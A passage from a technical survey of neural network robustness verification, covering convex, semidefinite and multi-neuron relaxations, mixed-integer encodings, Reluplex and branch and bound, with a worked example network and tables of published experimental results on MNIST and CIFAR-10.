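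The first two inequalities are the convex part of the ReLU constraint. The third replaces the non-convex upper limit with the straight line through $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The triangle is loosest at $z = 0$, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows any output up to $-ul/(u - l)$. This maximum is 0.5 when the range is $-1$ to 1, and doubling both bounds doubles it. A stable ReLU needs no triangle because its constraint is already linear.

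Wong and Kolter replace every unstable ReLU with a triangle. The logits that satisfy the new constraints form a polytope around the non-convex set of logits the network can produce, and a linear program finds the lowest margin over this polytope.

With a budget of $\varepsilon = 1.2$ in the worked network, the input to $h_2$ ranges from $-1.7$ to 0.7, so its upper line is

$$h_2 \le \frac{0.7\,(z_2 + 1.7)}{2.4} = \frac{0.7\,(1.2 - x)}{2.4}.$$

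The unit $h_3$ raises the margin, so the linear program sets it to its lowest allowed value, which is its true value. The relaxed margin is therefore

$$2 - x - 1.75\,(1.2 - x) + 4\max(-x - 0.9,\, 0),$$

and its minimum is $-0.775$, at $x = -0.9$. The true margin there is 0.5. The difference comes entirely from $h_2$, which the triangle allows to be 0.6125 when its true value is 0.4. The true minimum over the ball is 0.2, at $x = -1.2$, so the network is robust at this budget but the relaxation fails to prove it. Smaller balls give narrower ranges and tighter triangles. The relaxation proves robustness up to a budget of about 1.01, which is 28% below the minimal perturbation of 1.4.

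### Bounds without a linear-programming solver

A linear program with a variable for every neuron is slow to solve for each image and each rival class. Wong and Kolter avoid this by using the dual program, where any feasible solution gives a lower bound on the relaxed minimum. They show that such a bound can be computed with a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network, similar to backpropagation.

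The pass starts from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each unstable ReLU with the triangle's upper line if the unit's weight is negative, or with a line $\alpha z$ if the weight is positive, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 so that the line never lies above the ReLU. This gives an affine lower bound on the margin in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and the pass repeats the step until it reaches the pixels. The final bound is $c \cdot x' + c_0$, and its minimum over an $L_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ is $c \cdot x + c_0 - \varepsilon\|c\|_1$.

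The triangles in deeper layers also require values for $l$ and $u$, which the method computes by running the same procedure on each hidden neuron, one layer at a time. Errors compound because a loose range in one layer makes its triangles larger, which loosens the ranges in the next.

Every choice of $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, but some bounds are better than others. Wong and Kolter make the lower line parallel to the upper one by setting $\alpha = u/(u - l)$. Two later methods, CROWN and DeepPoly, set $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 for each neuron, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the area between the lines and the ReLU's graph the relaxation error.

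A smaller area does not guarantee a better bound. For $h_3$ in the worked network, a slope of 0 leaves the smallest area and gives a bound of $-1.0$ on the margin. Wong and Kolter's slope of 0.125 leaves an area 75% larger but gives a better bound, $-0.85$. The best slope, 0.1875, gives $-0.775$, the same bound as the linear program. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient steps.

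### The best layer-by-layer relaxation

By 2019 there were many methods of this kind, but it was unclear whether their bounds were loose because of their shortcuts or because of the triangle relaxation itself. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, by Salman, Yang and colleagues, answers this question by removing the shortcuts.

The paper first puts the existing methods into one framework, in which each method replaces every activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. The tightest choice is the convex hull of the function's graph, which for a ReLU is the triangle. Methods based on a dual problem can't do better than this relaxation. That is obvious for the dual of the relaxed problem but surprising for the Lagrangian dual of the original, non-convex problem. The Lagrangian dual adds each constraint to the objective with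 a multiplier and chooses the multipliers that give the highest lower bound. Salman and colleagues prove that for ReLUs and several other activation functions, it gives the same bound as the best layer-by-layer relaxation.

They then computed that bound by solving linear programs. Two for each hidden neuron, solved in order of depth, gave the tightest values of $l$ and $u$ that the relaxation allows. One more for each rival class gave the lowest margins. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years.

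The first experiment measured robust error on MNIST. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unmodified or after some perturbation within an $L_\infty$ budget. Projected gradient descent gives a lower bound on this share, since it may miss attacks, and a relaxation gives an upper bound, since it may fail to certify robust images. The reference values come from an exact mixed-integer solver limited to one hour per problem, and they are ranges where the solver ran out of time on some images. All the networks in the table have two hidden layers of 100 units.

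| Training | $\varepsilon$ | Gradient attack | Exact solver | Best triangle bound | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
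| Against the relaxation | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network at 0.1, even the best triangle bound is at least 27 percentage points too high. Salman and colleagues conclude that solving the relaxation exactly does not significantly narrow the gap. This somewhat understates the improvement. For an adversarially trained network at 0.05, the triangle bound was 23.29%, compared with 33.09% for Wong and Kolter's bound, and the true value was between 6.11% and 11.38%. Solving the relaxation exactly therefore removed between 36% and 45% of the excess. Most of the excess remained, however, and the exact solution requires far too much computation for ordinary use.

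The networks trained against the relaxation behave differently. At 0.3 the best triangle bound is only 0.32 points above the true robust error, while the gradient attack is 2.56 points below it. At 0.1 the attack is closer, at 1.06 points too low, while the triangle bound is 2.79 points too high.

The second experiment bounded the minimal perturbation itself, for ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the distance at which the gradient attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the distance the relaxation certified. This ratio was below 1.5 for MNIST networks trained against the relaxation, and between 1.5 and 2 for every CIFAR-10 network. Ten images are a small sample, and a ratio between two bounds cannot show how much of the gap comes from the attack. The exact solver's results in the first experiment are better evidence that the relaxation causes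 much of it.

Salman and colleagues use "barrier" to mean that no method in their framework can give a better bound than the one they computed, however it chooses its lines. The triangle is the best relaxation of a single ReLU, but relaxing each ReLU separately in this way does not give the best relaxation of the whole network. They exclude methods that relax several constraints together, including semidefinite ones. They also note that a loose bound can still be useful for training, since a network can learn to be robust in a way that the bound can verify.

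### The semidefinite relaxation

The relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues lies outside that framework. It starts from the quadratic form of the ReLU constraint, $h \ge 0$, $h \ge z$ and $h^2 = hz$. Collect the number 1, the inputs and the hidden outputs in a vector $v$, and let $P = vv^\top$ be the matrix of all products of two entries of $v$. Because $z$ is an affine function of the inputs, the condition $h^2 = hz$ is linear in the entries of $P$. The limits $l \le x \le u$ on an input also become linear:

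$$x^2 \le (l + u)\,x - lu.$$

The only remaining non-convex condition is that $P$ must be the outer product of a vector with itself. The relaxation replaces it with the weaker condition that $P$ is positive semidefinite, which means $w^\top P w \ge 0$ for every vector $w$. These matrices form a convex set, and it is easy to test whether a matrix belongs to it, which is not true of the completely positive matrices described earlier. The result is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can handle when it is not too large.

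Probability gives a simple way to see how loose this is. A positive semidefinite matrix with a 1 in its first corner is a table of average products for some random choice of inputs and outputs. The relaxed attacker therefore chooses a distribution instead of a single input, and the condition $h^2 = hz$ has to hold only on average. Suppose $z$ has mean $\bar z$ and standard deviation $s$, and $h$ has mean $\bar h$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The covariance of $h$ and $z$ is at most $s\sigma$, so averaging the condition gives

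$$\bar h^2 + \sigma^2 \le \bar h \bar z + s\sigma, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad \bar h^2 - \bar h \bar z \le s\sigma - \sigma^2 \le \frac{s^2}{4}.$$

Solving the quadratic inequality for $\bar h$ gives

$$\bar h \le \frac{\bar z + \sqrt{\bar z^2 + s^2}}{2}.$$

With no spread, this is exactly $\max(\bar z, 0)$. The looseness grows with $s$, which the input limits keep in check.

In the worked network with $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the semidefinite relaxation limits the average of $x^2$ to at most 1.44. At a mean of $x = -0.9$, the variance is then at most 0.63, and $h_2$ can reach 0.644, compared with 0.6125 under the triangle relaxation. The semidefinite bound on the margin is $-0.97$, which is looser than the triangle's $-0.775$, even with $h_1$ replaced by its linear formula. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that the triangle is tighter for a single ReLU considered alone, and that the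 semidefinite relaxation is tighter when several ReLUs share inputs.

A second small network shows the advantage. It has two inputs between $-1$ and 1, both starting at 0, and the margin

$$m = 2.5 - \max(x_1 + x_2,\, 0) - \max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0).$$

The two ReLU outputs add up to at most 2, so the lowest margin is 0.5. At the input $(1, 0)$, the triangle relaxation allows each output to be 1.5, which gives a margin of $-0.5$. The semidefinite relaxation limits the total to $1 + \sqrt 2 \approx 2.41$, so its lower bound on the margin is about 0.09, just enough to prove robustness.

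Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this advantage grows with network size. They take a network with $d$ inputs, $m$ hidden units and random weights of $+1$ or $-1$, and bound the largest possible sum of its hidden outputs when every input is between $-1$ and $1$. The triangle bound is at least $md/2$. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$. When $m = d$, the semidefinite bound is smaller by a factor of order $\sqrt d$.

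They also compared the two relaxations on 1,000 MNIST test images with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1. On a network with one hidden layer, trained with an earlier gradient-based certificate, the triangle relaxation failed to certify 97% of the images and the semidefinite one failed on 20%. A gradient attack succeeded on 15%. On a network trained against the triangle relaxation, the triangle relaxation failed on 22% and the semidefinite one on 20%. The largest difference was on an adversarially trained network with three hidden layers, where the triangle relaxation certified none of the images and the semidefinite one certified 82%. This last result probably exaggerates the semidefinite relaxation's advantage, because both methods used simple interval arithmetic for the ranges in the deeper layers, whereas the best triangle bound of Salman and colleagues computes much tighter ranges. With one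 hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives exact ranges, so the difference between 97% and 20% comes from the relaxations.

The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image, compared with five for the linear program. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that such programs are still impractical for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons, while bound propagation handles networks with millions.

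Recent work therefore puts semidefinite constraints inside bound propagation, mainly for $L_2$ attacks. α-CROWN encloses the possible inputs to each layer in a box, and the corners of a box around an $n$-dimensional ball are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the factor is 28. SDP-CROWN, a 2025 method, intersects the box with an axis-aligned ellipsoid. A layer's weights usually rotate the ellipsoid, so the method has to enclose the result in a larger axis-aligned one, and over several layers the bound can become too loose to use.

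Chiu and colleagues keep the rotated shape as an additional constraint and replace the computationally demanding condition on the matrix with one that implies it and takes less computation. They tested five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without limits on how fast the output can change, a setting where SDP-CROWN does badly. Their verified accuracy was 17% to 57.5% higher than that of the previous best methods.

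### Relaxing a neuron over all its inputs

The triangle can also be improved without matrices. It relates a ReLU's output only to $z$, which is a weighted sum of many inputs, each with its own bounds. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) instead take the convex hull of the output and all of those inputs. They still relax one neuron at a time, but their relaxation can be much tighter than the triangle.

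For the first ReLU of the two-input network, the triangle's upper bound is $h \le \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + 2)$. The new relaxation has two upper bounds, $h \le x_1 + 1$ and $h \le x_2 + 1$, and the triangle's bound is their average. For the second ReLU, the new relaxation's upper bounds are $h \le x_1 + 1$ and $h \le 1 - x_2$. Adding the first ReLU's bound $x_2 + 1$ to the second's bound $1 - x_2$ shows that the outputs total at most 2, so the relaxation gives the exact minimum margin of 0.5. The worked network has only one input, so the new relaxation of its ReLUs is the same as the triangle.

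A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many of these upper limits. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show how to find the limit that a given point violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs. This makes the limits practical as cutting planes, which are inequalities that a solver adds only when its current solution violates them. Their method solves the triangle's linear program, adds the most violated limit for each neuron, and solves again, for three rounds. A faster version uses bound propagation and replaces the triangle's upper line with one of the new limits where that helps.

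They tried to verify the first 1,000 test images for each of seven networks, excluding those the network misclassified. The table shows the number verified for five of the networks. The name of a fully connected network gives its number of layers and units per layer. kPoly is an earlier method that relaxes small groups of neurons in a layer together. The last column gives the number of images for which a gradient attack found no adversarial example, which is the most any method could verify.

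| Network | Triangle, linear program | Fast version | Linear program with cuts | kPoly | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 201 | 279 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 307 | 392 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 242 | 274 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 743 | 691 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 373 | 390 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

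The fast version verified more images than the triangle's linear program on six of the seven networks, so it exceeded the barrier of Salman and colleagues in less time. On the 9 × 200 network it took 57 seconds per image, compared with 47 minutes for the triangle's linear program and 58 minutes for the linear program with cuts. Even with cuts, 413 images remain undecided on the 6 × 100 network, and the experiment does not show how many of them are robust.

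### Relaxing several neurons together

In the worked network, the triangle's bound is loose because it allows $h_2$ to be too large while $h_3$ is zero. Real inputs that make $h_2$ large also switch $h_3$ on. A single inequality captures this connection. For $\varepsilon = 1.2$, every real input satisfies

$$6h_2 - 4h_3 \le 1.25\,(1.2 - x).$$

To check this, we move $x$ to the left-hand side and find the largest value of $6h_2 - 4h_3 + 1.25x$ for each combination of ReLU states. It is 1.5 when both units are inactive, 1.275 when only $h_2$ is active, and 1.5 when both are active. The inequality therefore holds with the constant $1.25 \times 1.2 = 1.5$. With this inequality, the relaxed margin is at least $2 - x - 1.25(1.2 - x) = 0.5 + 0.25x$, whose minimum over the ball is 0.2, the exact answer.

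The table compares the relaxations on the worked network. Interval arithmetic, the crudest, bounds each unit's output separately, even though the outputs all depend on the same $x$.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at $\varepsilon = 1.2$ | Largest budget certified |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −3.4 | 0.71 |
| Bound propagation, lower slope 0 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | −0.97 | 0.97 |
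| Wong and Kolter's slopes | −0.85 | 1.00 |
| Triangle, linear program | −0.775 | 1.01 |
| Convex hull of $h_2$ and $h_3$ together | 0.2 | 1.4 |

A larger network has too many groups of neurons to treat them all this way. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, choose two or three unstable neurons in one layer, using a score that estimates how much each one loosens the bound on the output. They then build inequalities that combine these neurons with coefficients of $-1$, 0 or 1. This gives 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so they stop at three. They find the constant in each inequality as above, by computing a bound for each combination of neuron states and keeping the weakest.

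The method was added to Marabou, a verifier that also splits ReLUs into cases, and used only for the first round of bounds. With a limit of 235 minutes per problem, Marabou then solved 301 of 344 robustness problems on MNIST networks. It solved 202 with its usual bound propagation, and only 94 when it built joint inequalities for nearly all neurons, because computing them took too much of the time.

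On the piecewise-linear networks, the new method solved 245 of 272 problems and ordinary bound propagation solved 174. Of the 71 additional problems, 65 came from one network with eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs. The new method solved three more on a network with 14 narrower layers and none on a network that mixes several kinds of unit.

### What joint relaxations cannot express

These experiments leave open whether a relaxation could close the gap completely if it covered enough neurons at once. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that it could not if it treats each layer separately. This holds even for the best possible relaxation of this kind, which takes the convex hull of a whole layer's inputs and outputs.

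For a network with one hidden layer this relaxation is exact, because the margin is linear in the layer's outputs. It fails when there is a second hidden layer. In their example, two inputs between $-1$ and 1 feed the ReLUs

$$u_1 = \max(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5,\, 0), \qquad u_2 = \max(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5,\, 0),$$

and a second layer computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both positive, their sum is $-2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1. Otherwise at least one of them is zero. The output is therefore never below 1. But the first layer can produce both $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, so its convex hull contains their midpoint, $(1, 1)$, where the second layer outputs 0. The constraints on the second layer only link its inputs to its outputs, and they cannot rule out a point that the first layer's relaxation has already allowed.

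Mao and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large, and they extend the result to relaxations that treat any fixed number of consecutive layers together. For an attack, the size of the error matters less than the sign of the margin, since multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 also multiplies the error by 100 without changing any label. The relaxation can get this sign wrong. Subtracting 0.5 from the output in the example gives a true margin that is always at least 0.5, while the relaxed minimum is $-0.5$ or lower.

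Mao and colleagues also prove that joint relaxations can give exact bounds where single-neuron relaxations cannot. Adding a polynomial number of suitable ReLUs to a network, without changing the function it computes, makes the best layer-by-layer relaxation exact. Such rewriting cannot always make the triangle relaxation exact. They cite a 2024 proof by Baader and colleagues that the triangle cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. For example, if the network computes $x_2 + \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ for inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle's upper bound at $(1, 1)$ is 1.5, although the true value is 1.

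This impossibility result covers relaxations that link each ReLU's output only to its own input $z$. It does not cover the relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, which adds the constraint $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) \le 1 - x_2$ and therefore gives the exact upper bound of 1. The two papers use "single-neuron" in different senses.

Exact verification is NP-hard, so every relaxation that can always be solved in polynomial time leaves a gap on some networks, unless P = NP. The barrier that Salman and colleagues describe applies to only one family of relaxations, but their experiments show that the gap also appears on trained networks.

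### From a relaxed solution to an attack

The solution of a relaxation includes an input $x'$ and values for all the hidden units, but the network may compute different hidden values at $x'$. The simplest repair is to discard the hidden values and run the network on $x'$. If the network misclassifies $x'$, then $x'$ is a real attack. If not, $x'$ can still be a good starting point for a local search.

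With a budget of 1.5, the triangle relaxation of the worked network has its minimum at $x = -0.9$. The true margin there is 0.5, so this input is not an attack. But a downhill search from this point moves left and reaches a margin of zero at $x = -1.4$, the nearest attack. A downhill search from the original input moves right and stops at the edge of the ball, $x = 1.5$, where the margin is still 0.5. The relaxation helps here because its minimum is on the same side of the original input as the attack, but this is not guaranteed in general.

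Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Generation of Low Distortion Adversarial Attacks via Convex Programming*, repeat this kind of repair many times. They run the network on the current image, record which ReLUs are active, and solve a convex program for the nearest image with the target label, keeping those states fixed. The program leaves out the inequalities that keep the image inside the linear region, so some of the fixed states may be wrong at the solution. They therefore repeat the process from the solution until the states stop changing. The hidden values in the program then match the ones the network computes, so the image is a real attack.

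The states may also keep changing from one round to the next. To prevent this, the algorithm adds a penalty on the distance from the previous round's image to the objective, and raises the penalty's weight $\lambda$ until the states stop changing. In the experiments, this always happened at some value of $\lambda$.

Zhang and colleagues call their program a convex relaxation, but its feasible set leaves out some real attacks, so its optimum is not a lower bound on the distance to the nearest attack. On the worked network it takes the same steps as DeepFool, to 2 from the starting input and to $-1.4$ from $x = -0.6$. Unlike DeepFool, it measures every distance from the original image instead of the latest one. If the penalty is zero in the last round, the result is the nearest attack with that target label in its own linear region, because the program minimised the distance over a larger set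 that includes all such attacks.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, attacking 500 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 towards all nine wrong labels. Both their method and Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time. On CIFAR-10, the average $L_\infty$ distance was 0.0149 for the convex programs and 0.0181 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, a reduction of 18%, and the reduction was 31% for the easiest target label. The average $L_2$ distances were almost equal, at 0.645 and 0.648. The improvement is thus mostly in the $L_\infty$ norm, which suits gradient descent least because the largest single change depends on only one pixel at a time. They did not compute lower bounds for these images, so the experiment does not show how far either attack was from the minimal perturbation.

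## Exact solvers: integer programming and branch and bound

A convex relaxation leaves a gap because it allows hidden values that the network never computes. Exact solvers start with the same relaxations, but when a relaxation is inconclusive, they also try each unstable neuron in both of its states. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the relaxation is exact, so with enough time the solver finds a real attack or proves that none exists. The problem is NP-hard, so the time needed may be exponential in the number of unstable neurons, and the actual time on trained networks has to be measured by experiment.

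### A binary variable for each ReLU

Tjeng and colleagues write the attack as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that the input $z$ to a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. The encoding adds a variable $a$, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le ua, \qquad h \le z - l(1 - a).$$

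Setting $a = 0$ gives the inactive ReLU. The third inequality becomes $h \le 0$, which together with the first gives $h = 0$. The second then requires $z \le 0$, and the fourth always holds because $z \ge l$. Setting $a = 1$ gives the active ReLU. The fourth inequality becomes $h \le z$, which together with the second gives $h = z$. The first then requires $z \ge 0$, and the third always holds because $z \le u$.

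The only non-convex condition left is that $a$ must be a whole number. If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the last two inequalities become

$$\frac hu \;\le\; a \;\le\; 1 - \frac{h - z}{-l}.$$

A suitable $a$ exists exactly when the left side is no larger than the right, which rearranges to $h \le u(z - l)/(u - l)$. This is the upper side of the triangle, so relaxing the MILP gives back the triangle relaxation. In the worked network with $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the relaxed solution at $x = -0.9$ has $h_2 = 0.6125$ and $a = 0.875$. Because $a$ is not an integer, the solver must now try $a = 0$ and $a = 1$ separately.

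Max pooling takes one binary variable for each input. For $y = \max(x_1, \dots, x_m)$, with each $x_i$ between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the encoding is

$$y \ge x_i, \qquad y \le x_i + (1 - a_i)(u_{-i} - l_i), \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1,$$

where $u_{-i}$ is the largest upper limit among the other inputs. Exactly one $a_i$ equals 1, and for that input the inequalities give $y = x_i$. For every other input, the upper limit on $y$ is too high to have any effect.

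An input to a max-pooling window needs no binary variable if it can never be the largest. Suppose the four inputs of a window have the ranges 0 to 0.2, 0.1 to 0.4, 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.8. The last input is never below 0.5, so the first two cannot be the largest, and two binary variables are enough.

The same encoding handles the untargeted condition, because the largest rival logit is a maximum. The attack succeeds if this maximum is at least as large as the correct logit. One MILP therefore covers all the rival classes, which would otherwise need $K-1$ separate problems. The solver can again drop any class that cannot have the largest logit. On one MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues eliminated an average of 6.6 of the ten labels per image before the main search began.

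### How the ranges affect the search

Any $l$ and $u$ that enclose the true range of $z$ give a MILP with the same exact solution, but wider ranges make the relaxation looser, so the solver has to try more cases. The table shows the relaxed minimum margin of the worked network for $\varepsilon = 1.2$, where the true minimum is 0.2.

| Range assumed for the input to $h_2$ | How the range arises | Relaxed minimum |
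|---|---|---|
| −1.7 to 0.7 | Exact range within the ball | −0.775 |
| −1.7 to 1.7 | One limit used in both directions | −3.4 |
| −3.5 to 2.5 | Range over all allowed inputs | −6.85 |

Earlier MILP verifiers used ranges like those in the last two rows. Tjeng and colleagues compute ranges only over the ball of allowed perturbations and keep separate lower and upper limits.

The verifier also saves time when computing each neuron's range. It starts with interval arithmetic, which becomes loose in deeper layers, and runs a slower but tighter linear program only if the neuron still looks unstable. It stops once it proves the neuron stable, because a tighter range would not improve the encoding.

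Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each improvement by removing the improvements one at a time. The task was to decide whether each MNIST test image has an adversarial example within $L_\infty$ distance 0.1 for a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs.

| Version | Seconds per image, computing ranges | Seconds per image, solving | Average cases explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.9 |
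| Linear programs for every range | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| Ranges over all allowed images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 650 |
| One limit used in both directions | 4,465 | 133 | 1,279 |

The third row leaves out about an hour spent once on computing ranges that apply to every image. The full method spends 98% of its time on the ranges and almost none on the search. For more than 95% of the images, the solver settled the question without fixing any binary variables. This network suits the method unusually well because it was trained against a convex relaxation.

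Even with tight ranges for each neuron, the encoding can be strengthened. The four inequalities describe the ReLU's convex hull only when the range of $z$ is all that is known about it. Tjeng and colleagues note that the solver can add constraints because $z$ is a weighted sum of inputs with known limits. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give inequalities of this type. In the two-input network from the previous section, these make the relaxation exact, so the solver proves robustness without any splits, whereas the standard encoding needs two.

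### What the integer programs settled

Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on each network's full test set, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The table gives the robust error, or a range for it where the solver ran out of time on some images. The $L_\infty$ budget is 0.1 for the MNIST networks and 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 network.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Robust error | Seconds per image |
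|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 200, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 9.74% | 3.7 |
| MNIST, one layer of 500, semidefinite certificate | 500 | 298 | 14.36–30.81% | 312 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, against the relaxation | 4,804 | 121 | 4.38% | 3.5 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 4.21–7.21% | 136 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, against the relaxation | 48,064 | 312 | 2.73–2.74% | 46 |
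| CIFAR-10, residual, against the relaxation | 107,496 | 1,906 | 77.29–77.60% | 15 |

The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of solving time. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one took almost 40 times as long per image. Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of unstable neurons and the number of classes still in contention were better predictors. The CIFAR-10 network does not fit this pattern well, since it has the most unstable neurons but took fairly little time per image. One likely reason is that it misclassifies 73% of the test images without any perturbation, and those images need no search.

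A few images were also much harder than average. On the network with two layers of 200 units, the median image required no branching, and 95% required at most three cases. The hardest 1% required more than 2,000 cases each, and one required 103,481. So the exponential growth that the hardness proofs allow does seem to occur on trained networks, but only for a small share of images.

An exact solver that runs out of time can do worse than a relaxation. On the network with one layer of 500 units, the solver failed to finish on 372 images that an earlier semidefinite verifier had certified as robust. Tjeng and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver, for the results above. With GLPK, a free solver, verifying the small convolutional network trained against the relaxation took ten times as long, and the solver could only bound its robust error between 3.50% and 7.30%.

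Exact solutions also show how loose the lower bounds from relaxations are. Tjeng and colleagues computed the minimal perturbation for targeted attacks on 100 MNIST images, using small networks with ordinary training, and compared it with the lower bounds from four incomplete methods. In the $L_\infty$ norm, the best of these bounds was on average less than half the true distance. This gap comes entirely from the relaxation, whereas in the earlier comparisons between relaxations and gradient attacks, an unknown share of the gap came from the attack.

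### Reluplex and splitting only when forced

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids solving a linear program for every activation pattern by postponing the choice of whether each ReLU is active or inactive for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, which keeps all the equations satisfied while it moves variables that are outside their limits back inside. Reluplex treats the input $z$ and the output $h$ of each ReLU as separate variables, and temporarily allows $h \ne \max(z, 0)$. It first repairs any variable that is outside its limits. It then repairs any pair with $h \ne \max(z, 0)$ by changing $z$ or $h$ to match the other. A repair can push other variables outside their limits, so the process repeats.

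Suppose Reluplex looks for an attack on the worked network with $\varepsilon = 1.5$. At $x = 0$ the margin is 2, which is too high. Raising $h_2$ to $\tfrac13$ brings the margin to 0 and satisfies all the linear constraints, but the input to $h_2$ is $-0.5$, so the ReLU should output 0. The solver can fix this mismatch by raising the input to $\tfrac13$, which moves $x$ to $-\tfrac56$. The margin there is $\tfrac56$, which is still too high.

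The solver could keep raising $h_2$ and repairing the pairs in this way forever. Once $x$ passes $-0.9$, each round removes only a sixth of the remaining margin, so $x$ approaches $-1.4$ without reaching it. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits the ReLU into its two cases when the count reaches five. With $h_2$ and $h_3$ both fixed as active, the simplex method finds the attack at $-1.4$ immediately.

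Each split also narrows the ranges of other variables, which can fix more ReLUs without splitting them. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks that a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft uses to choose its advice. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. In their tests, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed all the others. Proving one safety property on 41 of the networks still took 1.5 million splits and about 110 hours in total, and the solver ran out of time on the other four.

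Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with Gurobi on eight simpler questions about these networks, with a limit of four hours each. Gurobi solved only three, in a second each, while Reluplex solved all eight within 93 seconds each. Gurobi failed whenever it had to split cases, according to its logs.

Tjeng and colleagues, who also used Gurobi, later reported the opposite result. Their MILP verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding minimal $L_\infty$ perturbations on small MNIST networks. They took the Reluplex times from an earlier paper instead of running both solvers on the same machine, but hardware is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The encoding is a more plausible explanation, because replacing the separate limits with symmetric ones made their verifier 1,300 times slower.

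### Branch and bound as an algorithm

MILP solvers and Reluplex follow the same general plan, known as branch and bound. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) presents a family of such algorithms that includes earlier verification methods as special cases. To decide whether an attack exists within a budget $\varepsilon$ for one rival class, the algorithm starts with a list that contains one case, the whole ball, and repeats these steps:

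1. Take a case from the list and use a relaxation to compute a lower bound on its margin.
2. If the bound is positive, or if no input satisfies the case's constraints, discard the case.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the input from the relaxed solution. If the margin there is zero or below, stop and return this input as an attack.
4. If it is not an attack, choose an unstable neuron and split the case in two, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. Add both to the list.

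If the list becomes empty, no attack exists within $\varepsilon$. The algorithm must stop because each split fixes one more neuron, and a case with no unstable neurons is an ordinary linear program. Solving that program gives the true margin, so step 2 or step 3 resolves the case.

For the worked network with $\varepsilon = 1.2$, one split is enough:

| Case | Inputs | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
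|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ball | $-1.2$ to $1.2$ | $-0.775$ | Split on $h_2$ |
| $h_2$ inactive | $-0.5$ to $1.2$ | 0.8 | Discard |
| $h_2$ active | $-1.2$ to $-0.5$ | 0.2 | Discard |

The lower of the two final bounds, 0.2, is the true minimum margin over the ball. Although $h_3$ is unstable in the last case, the solver doesn't have to split it, because $h_3$ raises the margin and the relaxation already gives $h_3$ its true value. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the case with $h_2$ active has a minimum of $-0.1$ at $x = -1.5$. Running the network on that input confirms the attack, and the algorithm stops.

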